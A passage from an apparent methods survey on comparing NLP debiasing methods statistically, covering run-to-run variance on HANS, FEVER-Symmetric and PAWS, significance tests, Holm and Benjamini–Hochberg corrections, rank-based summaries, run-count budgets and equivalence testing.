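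Mendelson and Belinkov report HANS accuracy only on examples where the shortcut fails, so their scores cannot be compared with the overall HANS scores. Ordinary BERT averaged 38.9 percent on the word-overlap examples, with a σ of 18.8. All eight debiased models had higher averages, but only six of the gains exceed the threshold. Confidence regularisation gained 14.3 points, below the threshold of 20.7, which is high because the baseline varies so much. On subsequence examples, where the baseline's σ was only 3.0, all eight gains pass.

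Two methods in their experiments also differed by much more than the spread. With the same kind of small bias model, trained beforehand, debiased focal loss scored 75.3 percent on the word-overlap examples and product of experts scored 63.5. The difference of 11.8 points is well above the threshold of 6.4. On the subsequence examples, the scores were 45.9 and 13.2 percent.

This comparison is better evidence that one method beats another than any of the leads on HANS in the nine papers, because both methods ran in the same code with five seeds each. But it covers only examples whose correct answer is "not entailment", and a model can score higher on these by giving that answer more often. Mendelson and Belinkov also swept hyperparameters for combinations that earlier papers had not tried, and report that some of these failed to converge. A developer choosing between the two losses would also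 need results on the other half of HANS and the number of failed runs for each loss.

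## Bold type, significance tests and averages over tasks

Bold type marks the highest number in a column, and readers easily take it to mean that the method in that row is the best. A lead of 0.1 points gets the same bold type as a lead of 10, whether the score comes from one run or the mean of six. Each column would still have a highest number even if every method in the table were equally good.

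### How often equal methods produce a winner

Suppose K methods have the same true HANS accuracy and their scores differ only by chance. The expected-maximum calculation used earlier for checkpoints shows how far the best score exceeds the true accuracy on average. The same approach gives its average lead over the runner-up. The table uses a run-to-run spread of 2.6 points.

| Equal methods | Best score above true accuracy, one run each | Lead over runner-up, one run each | Best score above true accuracy, five runs each | Lead over runner-up, five runs each |
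|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

As more methods are compared, the best score rises, but its lead over the second-best score shrinks. With five runs per method, chance alone produces a lead of about one point.

The threshold of 2.77σ for two single runs applies only to two methods chosen in advance. Someone who scans a table for the largest difference needs a higher threshold. When every method is compared with every other, the factor of 1.96 rises to 2.73 for five methods and 3.16 for ten (Demšar, 2006, *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*). On HANS, this raises the single-run threshold from 7.2 points to 10.0 for five methods and 11.6 for ten.

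Winning several columns is also less impressive than it looks. If K equal methods compete on T independent tasks, each has a 1/K chance of winning any one task, and the probability that some method wins more than half of them is

K × P(Binomial(T, 1/K) > T/2)

| Equal methods | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 63% | 43% |
| 5 | 52% | 29% | 10% |
| 10 | 28% | 9% | 1% |

Many papers on dataset bias use three challenge sets: HANS, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS. If five methods are equally good, one of them will score best on at least two of the three sets about half the time. The proposed method will do so a fifth as often, about 10 percent of the time. Columns in a results table that come from the same trained models aren't independent, so one lucky run can give a method the best score in several of them.

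In a May 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin counted how often the winner changed with the seed in real data. The audit covers sparse autoencoders rather than debiasing methods. Sparse autoencoders break a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each and scored them on 34 metrics. The same variant won with every seed on nine metrics, there were two different winners on 16, and each seed had a different winner on the other nine.

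If the four variants were equally good, there would be three different winners with probability 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375, or on about 13 of the 34 metrics. The observed count of nine is no more than chance predicts, and Chanin presents it only as an illustration. A breakdown of the variance gives better evidence, because the choice of variant made a clearly detectable difference on only seven metrics. The variants were very similar, and their rankings on different metrics were barely correlated (average correlation 0.08). For four autoencoders that differed much more, the correlation was 0.44. A metric may not measure quality even if the same variant always wins on it. This happened on nine metrics, and on one of them scores fell as training went on, which suggests that it doesn't measure quality.

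### Matching the test to the claim

A significance test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The suitable test depends on where the randomness comes from, and papers often state a different claim from the one they tested.

| Claim | Source of chance | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| One trained model beats another on text like the test set | Choice of test items | Paired bootstrap, or McNemar's test for accuracy |
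| One method beats another on this task | Training runs | t-test or permutation test over runs |
| One method tends to beat another on tasks of this kind | Choice of tasks | Wilcoxon signed-rank test or sign test |

The paired bootstrap compares two fixed translation systems by computing BLEU for both on the same resampled test sets. The more often the leading system scores lower than the other, the more its lead depends on particular sentences.

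A large difference in scores can be non-significant under the paired bootstrap. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) replaced one sentence of a Japanese–English system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the test found no significant difference. About 37 percent of bootstrap samples leave out the altered sentence, so the two versions score the same in those samples.

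McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one of two classifiers gets right. Suppose model A alone is right on 65 of the 677 PAWS pairs and model B alone on 40. A leads by 3.7 points, and

z = (65 − 40)/√(65 + 40) = 2.44

which gives p ≈ 0.015. The two trained models probably do differ. But with a run-to-run spread of 2.3 points on PAWS, two single runs of the same method can easily differ by 3.7 points, so the result says little about the methods.

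Comparing methods requires several runs of each, and the sample size is the number of runs. A permutation test pools the scores and calculates p as the share of ways to divide them into two groups that give a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction. With three runs per method, the six scores can be divided in 20 ways, so p can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.10, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs per method, the minimum is 2/70 = 0.03. A t-test can reach significance with fewer runs because it assumes normally distributed scores. The Multi-Bootstrap accounts for variation across both runs and test items.

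Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for claims about tasks in general. It ranks the differences between two methods by size, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks separately for the tasks each method won. His example compares a decision-tree learner with one tuned setting to the untuned version on 14 datasets. The rank sums are 93 and 12, and the difference is significant because the smaller sum is below the critical value of 21. The sign test, which only counts wins, is simpler and weaker. It requires 9 wins out of 10 tasks, or 15 out of 20, for significance.

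Most debiasing papers use too few tasks for either test to reach significance. A method that wins on three out of three tasks gets p = 2/8 = 0.25, and one that wins on five out of five gets p = 2/32 = 0.06. Results on three challenge sets can support claims about those three sets, but they can't statistically support a claim about tasks in general.

### How translation papers compare BLEU scores

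Marie and colleagues examined 769 papers on machine translation from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8 percent of them, and 74.3 percent used BLEU alone, with no other metric or human evaluation. In 2019 and 2020, the share using BLEU alone was 82.1 percent. The share of papers that tested for statistical significance peaked at 65.0 percent in 2011 and fell sharply from 2016.

Nearly 40 percent of the papers from 2019 and 2020 compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work. A paired test needs both systems' outputs, so researchers who have only a copied score can't run one. Copied scores may also not be comparable. Marie and colleagues raised one output's BLEU score from 25.5 to 27.8 by changing only how the text was split into words and punctuation. That 2.3-point gain is nearly four times the 0.6-point range across the debiasing methods that Lee, Koh and colleagues compared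 for English-to-German translation.

A system can score significantly higher on BLEU and still be the worse one. In a 2020 shared task, one Japanese–English system scored 1.1 BLEU higher than another, a significant difference. The second system scored slightly but not significantly higher on chrF, a metric based on short character sequences, and human judges also ranked it first.

### Correcting for many comparisons

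A table that compares five debiasing methods with a baseline on three tasks contains 15 comparisons. If no method had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 percent.

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (*Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, 2017) simulated two equally good algorithms on 100 independent datasets. Counting the datasets with p below 0.05, which they describe as common practice, produced at least one false claim in 96.3 percent of 1,000 simulations, compared with 0.1 percent for a count with a Bonferroni correction.

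Two corrections suit most results tables. Both start by sorting the m p-values from smallest to largest. Holm's procedure compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stops at the first p-value above its limit, and counts only the results before it as significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the i-th p-value with 0.05 × i/m, finds the last one within its limit, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Here are both procedures applied to six invented p-values.

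| p-value | Holm's limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.014 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.021 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.300 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without correction, five results are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four and Holm keeps one.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of making any false claims below 5 percent, however the tests depend on one another. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the expected share of accepted claims that are false below 5 percent, provided the tests are independent or positively related. Holm's procedure suits a paper that names the tasks on which its method wins, while Benjamini–Hochberg makes more sense for screening dozens of metrics or bias categories for follow-up. Demšar considers controlling the share of false claims less suitable for comparing algorithms because researchers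 must decide what share is acceptable, but the 5 percent limit used with Holm's procedure is also a choice.

Dror and colleagues also applied corrections for multiple comparisons to published results. In one case, they compared two systems that label words by part of speech in 23 languages. The difference between the systems had a p-value below 0.05 in eleven languages, and six of these remained significant after Holm's correction. Each system was better in three of those six. One system leads by 0.14 points on average over all 23 languages, which hides the clear differences in both directions.

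Counting only significant wins discards evidence, because results that are not significant individually can together indicate a real difference. In another of their cases, the parser Mate beat Redshift on all seven genres of English text, but only two of the differences had p below 0.05. Fisher's method, which combines p-values from independent datasets, showed that Mate was better on at least five. Demšar argues that an algorithm that beats another on 1,000 out of 1,000 datasets is surely better, even if no single win is significant.

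### Three summaries of one table

Authors who want a single ranking usually average the columns. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which proposes voting rules as an alternative, notes that averaging treats all the metrics as the same kind of quantity. BLEU points, accuracy points and fairness gaps are different kinds. A point of BLEU is a large change for a debiasing method, while a point of HANS accuracy is well within the run-to-run spread. A smaller fairness gap is better, so its sign must be reversed before averaging. If one paper gives the gap in percentage points and another gives it as a fraction, the gap counts a hundred times as much in the first paper's average.

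The following table is invented. Three debiasing methods are each applied to an inference model, an occupation classifier and a translation system.

| | HANS accuracy | Gender gap (lower is better) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 62.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 |
| Method A | 74.0 | 13.0 | 29.7 |
| Method B | 67.0 | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| Method C | 69.0 | 11.0 | 29.9 |
| Run-to-run spread (σ) | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

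The raw mean averages the scores on the three tasks, using 100 minus the gap in place of the gap. For A it is (74.0 + 87.0 + 29.7)/3 = 63.6. The standardised gain divides the improvement over the baseline on each task by that task's σ, then averages the results. For A, the gains are 12/2.5 = 4.8 on HANS, 3.0 on the gap and −1.5 on BLEU, with an average of 2.1. The mean rank orders the three methods on each task and averages each method's positions. A ranks first, third and second, so its mean rank is 2.

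| Summary | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean (higher is better) | **63.6** | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| Mean standardised gain (higher is better) | 2.1 | **2.8** | 2.4 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.00 | 2.33 | **1.67** |

Each summary has a different winner. Method A wins on the raw mean because of its 12-point gain on HANS. Method B wins on the standardised gain because it reduces the gender gap by nine times that task's spread. Method C is never last, so it wins on mean rank, though its raw mean is the lowest.

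Standardised gains make tasks with different units comparable, but they give the most weight to tasks with stable scores, which may not be the most important ones. On the HANS passives, for example, σ was only about 1 because nearly every run failed, so a gain of three points there would count as much as a gain of 36 points on the word-overlap examples as a whole. Errors in estimating σ also affect the results. If a handful of runs gave an estimate of 0.5 instead of 1.0 for the gender gap, every method's standardised gain on that task would double.

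No formula can determine how many BLEU points fairness is worth. Someone choosing a translation system could set explicit weights, or require a minimum BLEU and then compare gender accuracy. Reporting each score in its own column avoids this weighting and shows where a method fails. Ganesh and colleagues found that combining datasets hid HSIC's weakness on two small ones.

### What ranks gain and lose

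Ranks have no units, and one extreme score can't dominate them. Demšar objects to averages partly because an excellent result on one dataset can make up for poor results on most of the others. In *What are the best systems?*, Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend adding up each system's ranks, which gives the same order as the mean rank when every system has a score on every task. On three public language benchmarks, using ranks instead of mean scores left the top system unchanged but moved others. On XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the system with the third-best mean was sixth by ranks. When Colombo and colleagues dropped tasks at random, the order based on ranks changed less than the order based on means.

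However, ranks ignore the size of a difference. In the invented table, C's lead of 0.2 BLEU over A counts as much as A's lead of five points over C on HANS. The BLEU lead is only one standard deviation, and if it reversed in a new set of runs, A would have the best mean rank.

Mean ranks also have little statistical power with few tasks. For k methods on N tasks, Demšar gives the smallest difference in mean rank that is significant as

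CD = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where q is the same factor that replaced 1.96 above. For three methods on three tasks it is 2.34 × √(12/18) = 1.9, and the largest possible difference is 2. The formula is only approximate for so few tasks, but C's lead of 0.33 is clearly no evidence that it is better than A.

A less obvious fault of mean ranks is that the comparison between two methods can depend on which other methods are in the table. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) describes how this can happen when a paper includes weaker variants of its own method. Suppose a new method and an old one each win half the tasks, so both have a mean rank of 1.5. The paper then adds three variants of the new method that always score below it but beat the old method wherever the new one does. The old method is now fifth on half the tasks and first on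 the rest, so its mean rank becomes 3, while the new method's stays at 1.5. Debiasing papers often include such variants to show which parts of a method matter.

Benavoli and colleagues found the same effect in real results on 54 datasets. Whether the difference between two classifiers was significant depended on which two others were in the comparison, and it was significant for seven of ten choices. They recommend testing each pair with the Wilcoxon or sign test, which use only the two methods' scores, and correcting for the number of pairs.

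The problem also affects rankings made without a significance test. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models on each of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test by their average rank across accuracy, speed and answer length. In 44 subjects, adding a model reversed the order of two models already in the ranking.

Counting wins for each pair avoids this. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the number of tasks on which one model beats another does not change when other models are added to the table. In the invented example, C beats A on two of the three tasks and B on two, so it also wins by this count. But pairwise majorities can be circular. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51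 of the 57 subjects. They also prove that circles can't occur under certain conditions, for example if the models can be ordered so that, on each measure, scores peak at one model and fall with distance from it in either direction. Authors can check their own table for circles before relying on majorities.

### Marking every method that might be best

In a table of ten methods and six tasks, bold type saves the reader from searching 60 numbers for the highest in each column. A developer who must pick one method can also sensibly choose the one with the highest score, even if its lead isn't significant, provided the methods require the same resources. But bold entries alone don't support a claim that one method outperforms the rest.

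Authors can keep the convenience and avoid the false claim by bolding every method that the data can't distinguish from the best. In the HANS comparison in *Mind the Trade-off*, product of experts led confidence regularisation by 0.1 points, the learned mixin by 4.3 and ordinary BERT by 8.1. Demšar's factor for four methods is 2.57. With the printed spreads, the learned mixin would lose its bold type if it were 2.57 × √(2.6²/5 + 2.4²/5) = 4.1 points behind the top score, and its 4.3-point gap narrowly exceeds that. Only product of experts and confidence regularisation would be in bold.

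That result is fragile because each σ comes from only five runs. Allowing for this raises the threshold to about 5 points, and then all three debiasing methods are in bold and only BERT is not. This is a fair summary of the evidence on HANS, which shows that debiasing helps but not which of the three methods is best.

This kind of marking also has weaknesses. Authors can't apply it to copied scores that come without a spread. It also puts more methods in bold when there are fewer runs, because noisy scores are harder to tell apart, so a poor method can appear in bold just because it had too few runs. Readers also need the number of runs and the spread for each score to tell a well-measured tie from a lack of data.

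## A protocol for comparing methods over several tasks

Researchers can avoid most of the problems described so far by making the main choices before they see any test scores. The protocol below lists those choices in order and gives the reason for each.

1. State the claim and name one primary bias measure for each task. Every extra measure is another chance of a lucky win.
2. Run all methods in one codebase, along with an undebiased baseline that gets its own hyperparameter search. Copied scores bring in other teams' settings, and a weak baseline inflates every gain.
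3. Give each method the same tuning budget and publish the search ranges. Otherwise the gain may come from the extra tuning.
4. Fix one selection rule per task before testing. A rule chosen afterwards can favour either side.
5. Split the bias data into a selection part and a test part. The test score then contains no luck from the selection.
6. Report the results under a second rule as well, such as keeping the last checkpoint. This shows whether the ranking depends on the rule.
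7. Calculate how many runs the claim needs, and use the same seeds for all methods. Too few runs can't detect the difference, and shared seeds may cancel some of the noise.
8. Publish the scores of every run, including failed ones. Others can then check the spread and try a different rule.
9. Give the difference and its interval for each task before any average or ranking. A summary can hide a task on which the method fails.

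### Tuning and selection

*Winning by Peeking* (2026) compares AutoML systems, which choose and tune models automatically, and shows how much steps 3 to 5 can matter. Under the original protocol, a system called Orcetra won 59.4 percent of its comparisons. Its win rate fell to 34.3 percent when the researchers repeated the work with selection on validation data, a single evaluation on the test set, an enforced time limit and an equal share of the machine for each system. The selection rule accounted for 4.8 points of the drop, and computing resources for most of the rest.

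A selection rule also has to cover the case where no model meets its conditions. If no model improves on the baseline for both groups, Tan and colleagues accept one that helps the worse-off group at the other's expense. If every model harms both groups, they take the one closest to the baseline, because a model that guesses at random could otherwise be selected for having no gap between the groups. For natural language inference, a similar rule might keep only checkpoints within one point of the baseline's MNLI accuracy, then take the one with the highest score on the selection part of HANS. If no checkpoint qualifies, it might take the one with the highest MNLI accuracy.

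Near-copies shouldn't be split between the two parts of the bias data. HANS has five templates in each of its six categories, so researchers could use two for selection and three for testing. In FEVER-Symmetric, the four pairs built from one original example should stay in the same part. Splitting leaves fewer test items. Setting aside 200 of the 677 Quora pairs in PAWS for selection raises the sampling error from 1.8 to 2.2 points at 33 percent accuracy. Scores on part of a challenge set also aren't directly comparable with published scores on the whole set, which is another reason to rerun the rival methods.

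### How many runs each method needs

Suppose two methods have the same run-to-run spread σ, and researchers train each one n times. The difference between their mean scores has a standard error of

s = σ√(2/n)

The difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it is more than 1.96s from zero. Now suppose that one method really is better by d points. The observed difference then varies around d, and in 80 percent of experiments it will be above d − 0.84s, because 80 percent of a normal distribution lies above that point. For the test to detect the difference 80 percent of the time, d − 0.84s must equal 1.96s. Substituting for s and solving for n gives

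n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/d² ≈ 15.7σ²/d²

Detecting a difference half as large therefore takes four times as many runs. The formula assumes that σ is known. A t-test estimates σ from the same runs, so it needs about one more run per method.

Many small experiments have low statistical power, which is the chance that a test detects a real difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a study outside language processing, found no significant difference in one environment with five seeds per method, but found a significant difference against every baseline with fifteen (p < 0.002). The researchers then simulated the test for a baseline whose worst-case score was 1.5 times that of their method. The power was 33 percent with five seeds, 69 percent with ten and 84 percent with fifteen.

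Comparisons based on single runs are even less reliable. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, simulated comparisons from the variation they had measured on five tasks, two of them with BERT. They counted a method as better if it led by about 2σ, the size of a typical published improvement. With one run per method, this rule wrongly declared a method better about 10 percent of the time and missed about 75 percent of meaningful improvements.

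The target difference d should be the smallest gain that would matter to someone using the model. If nobody knows what that is, Bouthillier and colleagues suggest requiring that a run of the better method beat a run of the other at least 75 percent of the time. For normally distributed scores with equal spreads, that means d = 0.95σ, which requires 18 runs per method on any task. But this default is based on the noise in the scores, so a gain that meets it may still be too small to matter in practice.

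Testing more claims also takes more runs. Four methods on four tasks give 24 pairwise comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for all 24 nearly doubles the number of runs needed, while a correction for four claims, one per task, raises it by 42 percent.

### A budget for four methods and four tasks

Suppose a team wants to compare ordinary training with three debiasing methods on inference, fact verification, paraphrase and translation. For inference, the spread on HANS is the one *Mind the Trade-off* reports for product of experts. For fact verification, Mendelson and Belinkov measured a spread of 2.0 points for ordinary BERT on version 1 of FEVER-Symmetric. For paraphrase, the spread on PAWS comes from end-to-end self-debiasing. The translation spread and the training times, given in hours on one graphics processor (GPU), are guesses.

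The target is three points on the first three tasks and five on translation, where the methods compared earlier differed by up to 27 points and each run is expensive. The planned number of runs includes the extra one for the t-test.

| Task and primary measure | Assumed σ | Target difference | Runs by formula | Planned runs per method | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference: HANS accuracy | 2.6 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 3 |
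| Fact verification: FEVER-Symmetric accuracy | 2.0 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Paraphrase: PAWS accuracy | 2.3 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Translation: WinoMT gender accuracy | 2.0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Each method needs 36 final runs, or 144 for all four. Testing 20 hyperparameter settings for each method on each task would add 320 runs. The total would then be 464 runs and 1,760 GPU hours, or a little over nine days on eight GPUs.

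Tuning takes 1,280 of those hours and the final runs take 480. With a single final run per method and task, the project would take 1,344 hours, so repeating the runs adds 31 percent to the total. This plan tests each task at the 5 percent level. It could not establish leads as small as those in the HANS papers. Detecting a two-point lead would take 28 runs per method, and a half-point lead would take about 425.

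The plan is to tune each method once and reuse the chosen settings in all its final runs. A separate search for every final run would take 10,080 hours. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 measurements took 1,070 hours with a new search for each and 21 hours with one shared search.

The disadvantage of a shared search is that its luck affects every run. If v is the variance of a single run and ρ the correlation between runs that share a search, the mean of k runs has variance

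v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k

The second term doesn't shrink to zero as k grows. With σ = 2.6 and ρ = 0.1, the standard error of 13 runs is 1.07 points instead of the 0.72 for independent runs. Bouthillier and colleagues advise varying everything else that is random, such as data order, dropout and the sample of training data, because this makes the runs less alike. When they varied only the initial weights, even 100 runs were at best about as informative as two runs with separate hyperparameter searches. When they varied everything except the tuning, 100 runs were as informative as between 2 and 100 runs with separate searches, depending on the task.

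### When shared seeds save runs

If method A and method B each train with seed 1, then with seed 2 and so on, researchers can subtract the scores seed by seed. Let ρ now be the correlation between the two methods' scores for the same seed. With equal spreads, the difference for one seed has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the number of seeds needed becomes

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²(1 − ρ)/d²

Pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if ρ is zero, and increases it if ρ is negative. A paired t-test also has fewer degrees of freedom, so it needs about two more runs than the formula gives. The table applies this to the three-point target on HANS, where the unpaired plan needs 13 runs.

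| Correlation between paired scores | Runs by formula | Runs for a paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 15 | 17 |
| 0 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5 |

The correlation can be very high. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, trained a simulated government's tax policy with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 seeds for both. The correlations for economic output and wealth inequality ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, the basic income lowered the inequality index by 0.039. The paired 95 percent interval was a fall of 0.027 to 0.052, while the unpaired interval ran from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018. Sharma suggests that a given seed leads both versions towards the same kind of policy.

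It is less clear that debiasing methods would share so much. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that some seeds for BERT's data order and initial weights were better than others, and that the worst were more likely to make training fail on small datasets. If those seeds are bad for every method, pairing will help. But Jordan found that when an image classifier was trained for a long time, the best seed on one half of the test set was no better than average on the other half. A seed whose advantage doesn't carry over to new test items may not help another method either.

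Two methods run with the same seed may still see the training data in different orders. An adversarial method, for example, draws extra random numbers to initialise its discriminator, which can change every later draw. Using separate random number generators for data order and initial weights avoids this.

It is safest to choose the number of runs as if the scores were uncorrelated, and still use shared seeds and a paired analysis. If the scores are correlated, the interval will be narrower than planned. A small pilot is a poor basis for planning fewer runs, because the correlation estimated from ten pairs of unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 0.33.

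### When the spread is uncertain

The budget depends on the square of σ, so a poor estimate of σ can make it much too small or too large. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, the spread on FEVER-Symmetric ranged from 1.6 to 3.9 points depending on the debiasing method. If both methods in a comparison had a σ of 3.9, the formula would give 27 runs for fact verification instead of 7.

Researchers can measure the spread in a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, suggests about ten seeds. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, found that calculating the number of runs directly from the pilot's variance estimate often gives too few, and that using an upper confidence bound on the variance instead substantially reduces this problem.

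An 80 percent upper bound, for example, multiplies the variance by 2.4 after a pilot of five runs and by 1.7 after ten. On HANS, with a pilot spread of 2.6, the number of runs would then rise from 12 to 29 or 20. If all four methods have similar spreads, five pilot runs of each can be pooled, which lowers the multiplier to 1.4 and the number of runs to 17. The pilot runs can count towards the total as long as nobody uses them to see which method is ahead.

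### When more runs cost too much

A team that fine-tunes a very large model may be able to afford only two or three runs per method. Rearranging the formula gives the smallest difference that n runs can detect with 80 percent power:

d = 2.8σ√(2/n)

With σ = 2.6, this is 7.3 points for two runs, 5.9 for three, 4.6 for five and 3.3 for ten. These figures are somewhat too low for so few runs because they treat σ as known. Three runs may therefore be enough to show that debiasing beats ordinary training on HANS, where most gains were between 5 and 13 points, but not to rank two debiasing methods. A paper with only three runs can instead make a weaker claim, such as that all three debiased models scored higher than all three baseline models.

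Reusing σ from a smaller or less compute-intensive experiment is risky. In the speech study by Ginjala and colleagues, the number of seeds needed for one fairness measure fell from five to one when they roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied.

A narrower comparison can also save computing time. Dropping translation from the worked example would save 768 of the 1,760 hours. Tan and colleagues made a similar choice when they tested only some of the sensitive attributes in their datasets. Cutting each search from 20 settings to 10 would save 640 hours, but it would put methods with more hyperparameters at the greatest disadvantage.

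### Reporting a difference or a tie

Suppose one method leads by 3.4 points in the HANS experiment, with 13 runs per method and a standard deviation of 2.6 points for each. The standard error of the lead is 2.6 × √(2/13) = 1.02 points, and the unpaired 95 percent interval is 1.3 to 5.5 points. The lead is probably real, but it could be much smaller than the target of three points.

This interval reflects differences between runs, which resampling the test items alone would miss. Researchers who find no difference between methods should also state the comparison's statistical power. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of language models that train on their own answers, recommends this.

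Debiasing papers often claim that a method preserves ordinary accuracy. A non-significant drop in accuracy doesn't support this claim, since a small experiment could easily miss a real drop. Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test instead. Researchers first choose a margin δ too small to matter, and can claim equivalence if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely between −δ and δ.

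In one of Knopov and Shvai's case studies, two training methods differed by less than 0.006 on a score from 0 to 1, but each had only two runs. Even if the methods were identical, two runs per method would have had about a 3 percent chance of showing that they were equivalent within 0.01. Raising that chance to 80 percent required 12 runs per method.

For two equally good methods, the usual approximation for 80 percent power is

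n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)²σ²/δ² ≈ 17.1σ²/δ²

On MNLI, where σ is about 0.3 points, showing that debiasing lowers accuracy by less than half a point takes about seven runs per method. On HANS, showing that two methods are within two points of each other takes 29 runs per method.

### What fairlib and the checklists cover

Existing tools cover parts of the protocol. For social bias in classification, the *fairlib* library comes closest to covering all of it. It runs its debiasing methods in one codebase, can apply one selection rule to all of them, and saves the settings and results of each run. When Shen and colleagues used it to rerun eight methods with a systematic search, four of them, including INLP and plain adversarial training, beat their originally published results, so a comparison using the published scores would have underrated them.

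Researchers using *fairlib* still have to decide how many runs a claim needs. On the occupation task, the three highest fairness scores in Shen and colleagues' table are 90.5, 90.6 and 90.7. With a typical spread of 0.8 points, five runs per method can reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more, and these scores differ by at most 0.2. *fairlib* also has no translation tasks, and its 14 methods do not include product of experts.

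Conference checklists cover more kinds of research, but they only concern what authors disclose. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to the NLP Reproducibility Checklist from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to state whether their paper included each item, but didn't have to include it. Only 45.9 percent of submissions reported a link to code. Fewer than half reported the number of hyperparameter trials, and fewer than half reported summary statistics such as a mean and variance.

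Even these figures may be too high because authors filled in the forms themselves. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, authors said they provided code for 38.8 percent of submissions, but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7 percent. Still, the checklist may have helped, since authors reported eight of ten items more often after its introduction than in the 2018 papers that Dodge and colleagues checked.

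Its successor, the Responsible NLP Checklist, also covers ethics. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the public forms from EMNLP 2025. Authors who answered "no" to an item had to explain why, but 44.9 percent of explanations in the main track were empty or had at most ten words. A short explanation can be adequate, so this is a rough measure of care. Answers contradicted each other in 15.5 percent of the forms, though only 2.8 percent had a contradiction in the section on experiments.

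| Part of the protocol | *fairlib* | NLP Reproducibility Checklist | Responsible NLP Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared code | Yes, for classification | Item on a link to code | Item on packages and settings |
| Equal tuning budgets | Left to the user | Item on the number of trials | Item on the search and best values |
| One selection rule | Yes, chosen by the user | Item on the selection criterion | No separate item |
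| Number of runs | Left to the user | Separate item at two of the four conferences | Item on whether a score is a mean, a maximum or a single run |
| Scores of every run | Saved automatically | No item | No item |

Researchers could answer either checklist in full after tuning their own method 100 times and the baseline once. The checklists would help readers notice the imbalance but wouldn't prevent it.

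### Methods that fit the protocol badly

One objection to a fixed protocol is that it favors some methods, such as those with few hyperparameters or those that can use group labels. In *fairlib*, Shen and colleagues ran INLP only once because the effect of a given number of projections depends heavily on the seed. They could have chosen the number separately for each seed and reported a mean and a spread, but they thought this might be unfair to the other methods, whose settings were fixed.

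The selection rule can be part of the method. For example, INLP's rule could be to stop projecting when a classifier on the selection data no longer beats guessing. Every run would apply that rule, even if the number of projections differed. This fits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's view that designers must supply a selection rule. The comparison can then include results under both the common rule and each method's own rule, provided they all use the same data and budget.

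A win that holds only under a method's own checkpoint selection rule, or only after 100 tuning trials, is a useful result if the claim states that condition. Reporting the expected best score after each number of trials shows at what tuning budget the ranking changes. Reporting the area under the trade-off curve avoids choosing a single debiasing strength. Publishing the protocol lets readers see which methods it might favour, since no protocol is neutral.

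### Prompted models

Some debiasing methods change only the prompt, for example by adding an instruction to ignore gender. These methods have no training run to repeat, so researchers repeat the test across the remaining sources of variation, which are the model's random choice of words, the wording of the prompt and how it conveys a person's group.

The formula for n still works if σ is the spread over repeated evaluations. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) applies it to agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, and finds a median σ of 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point difference then takes 9 runs per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. For single-answer bias tests, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) generates 25 answers to each prompt. It leaves out answers that its software can't read, so a comparison should also report how many answers each method loses this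 way.

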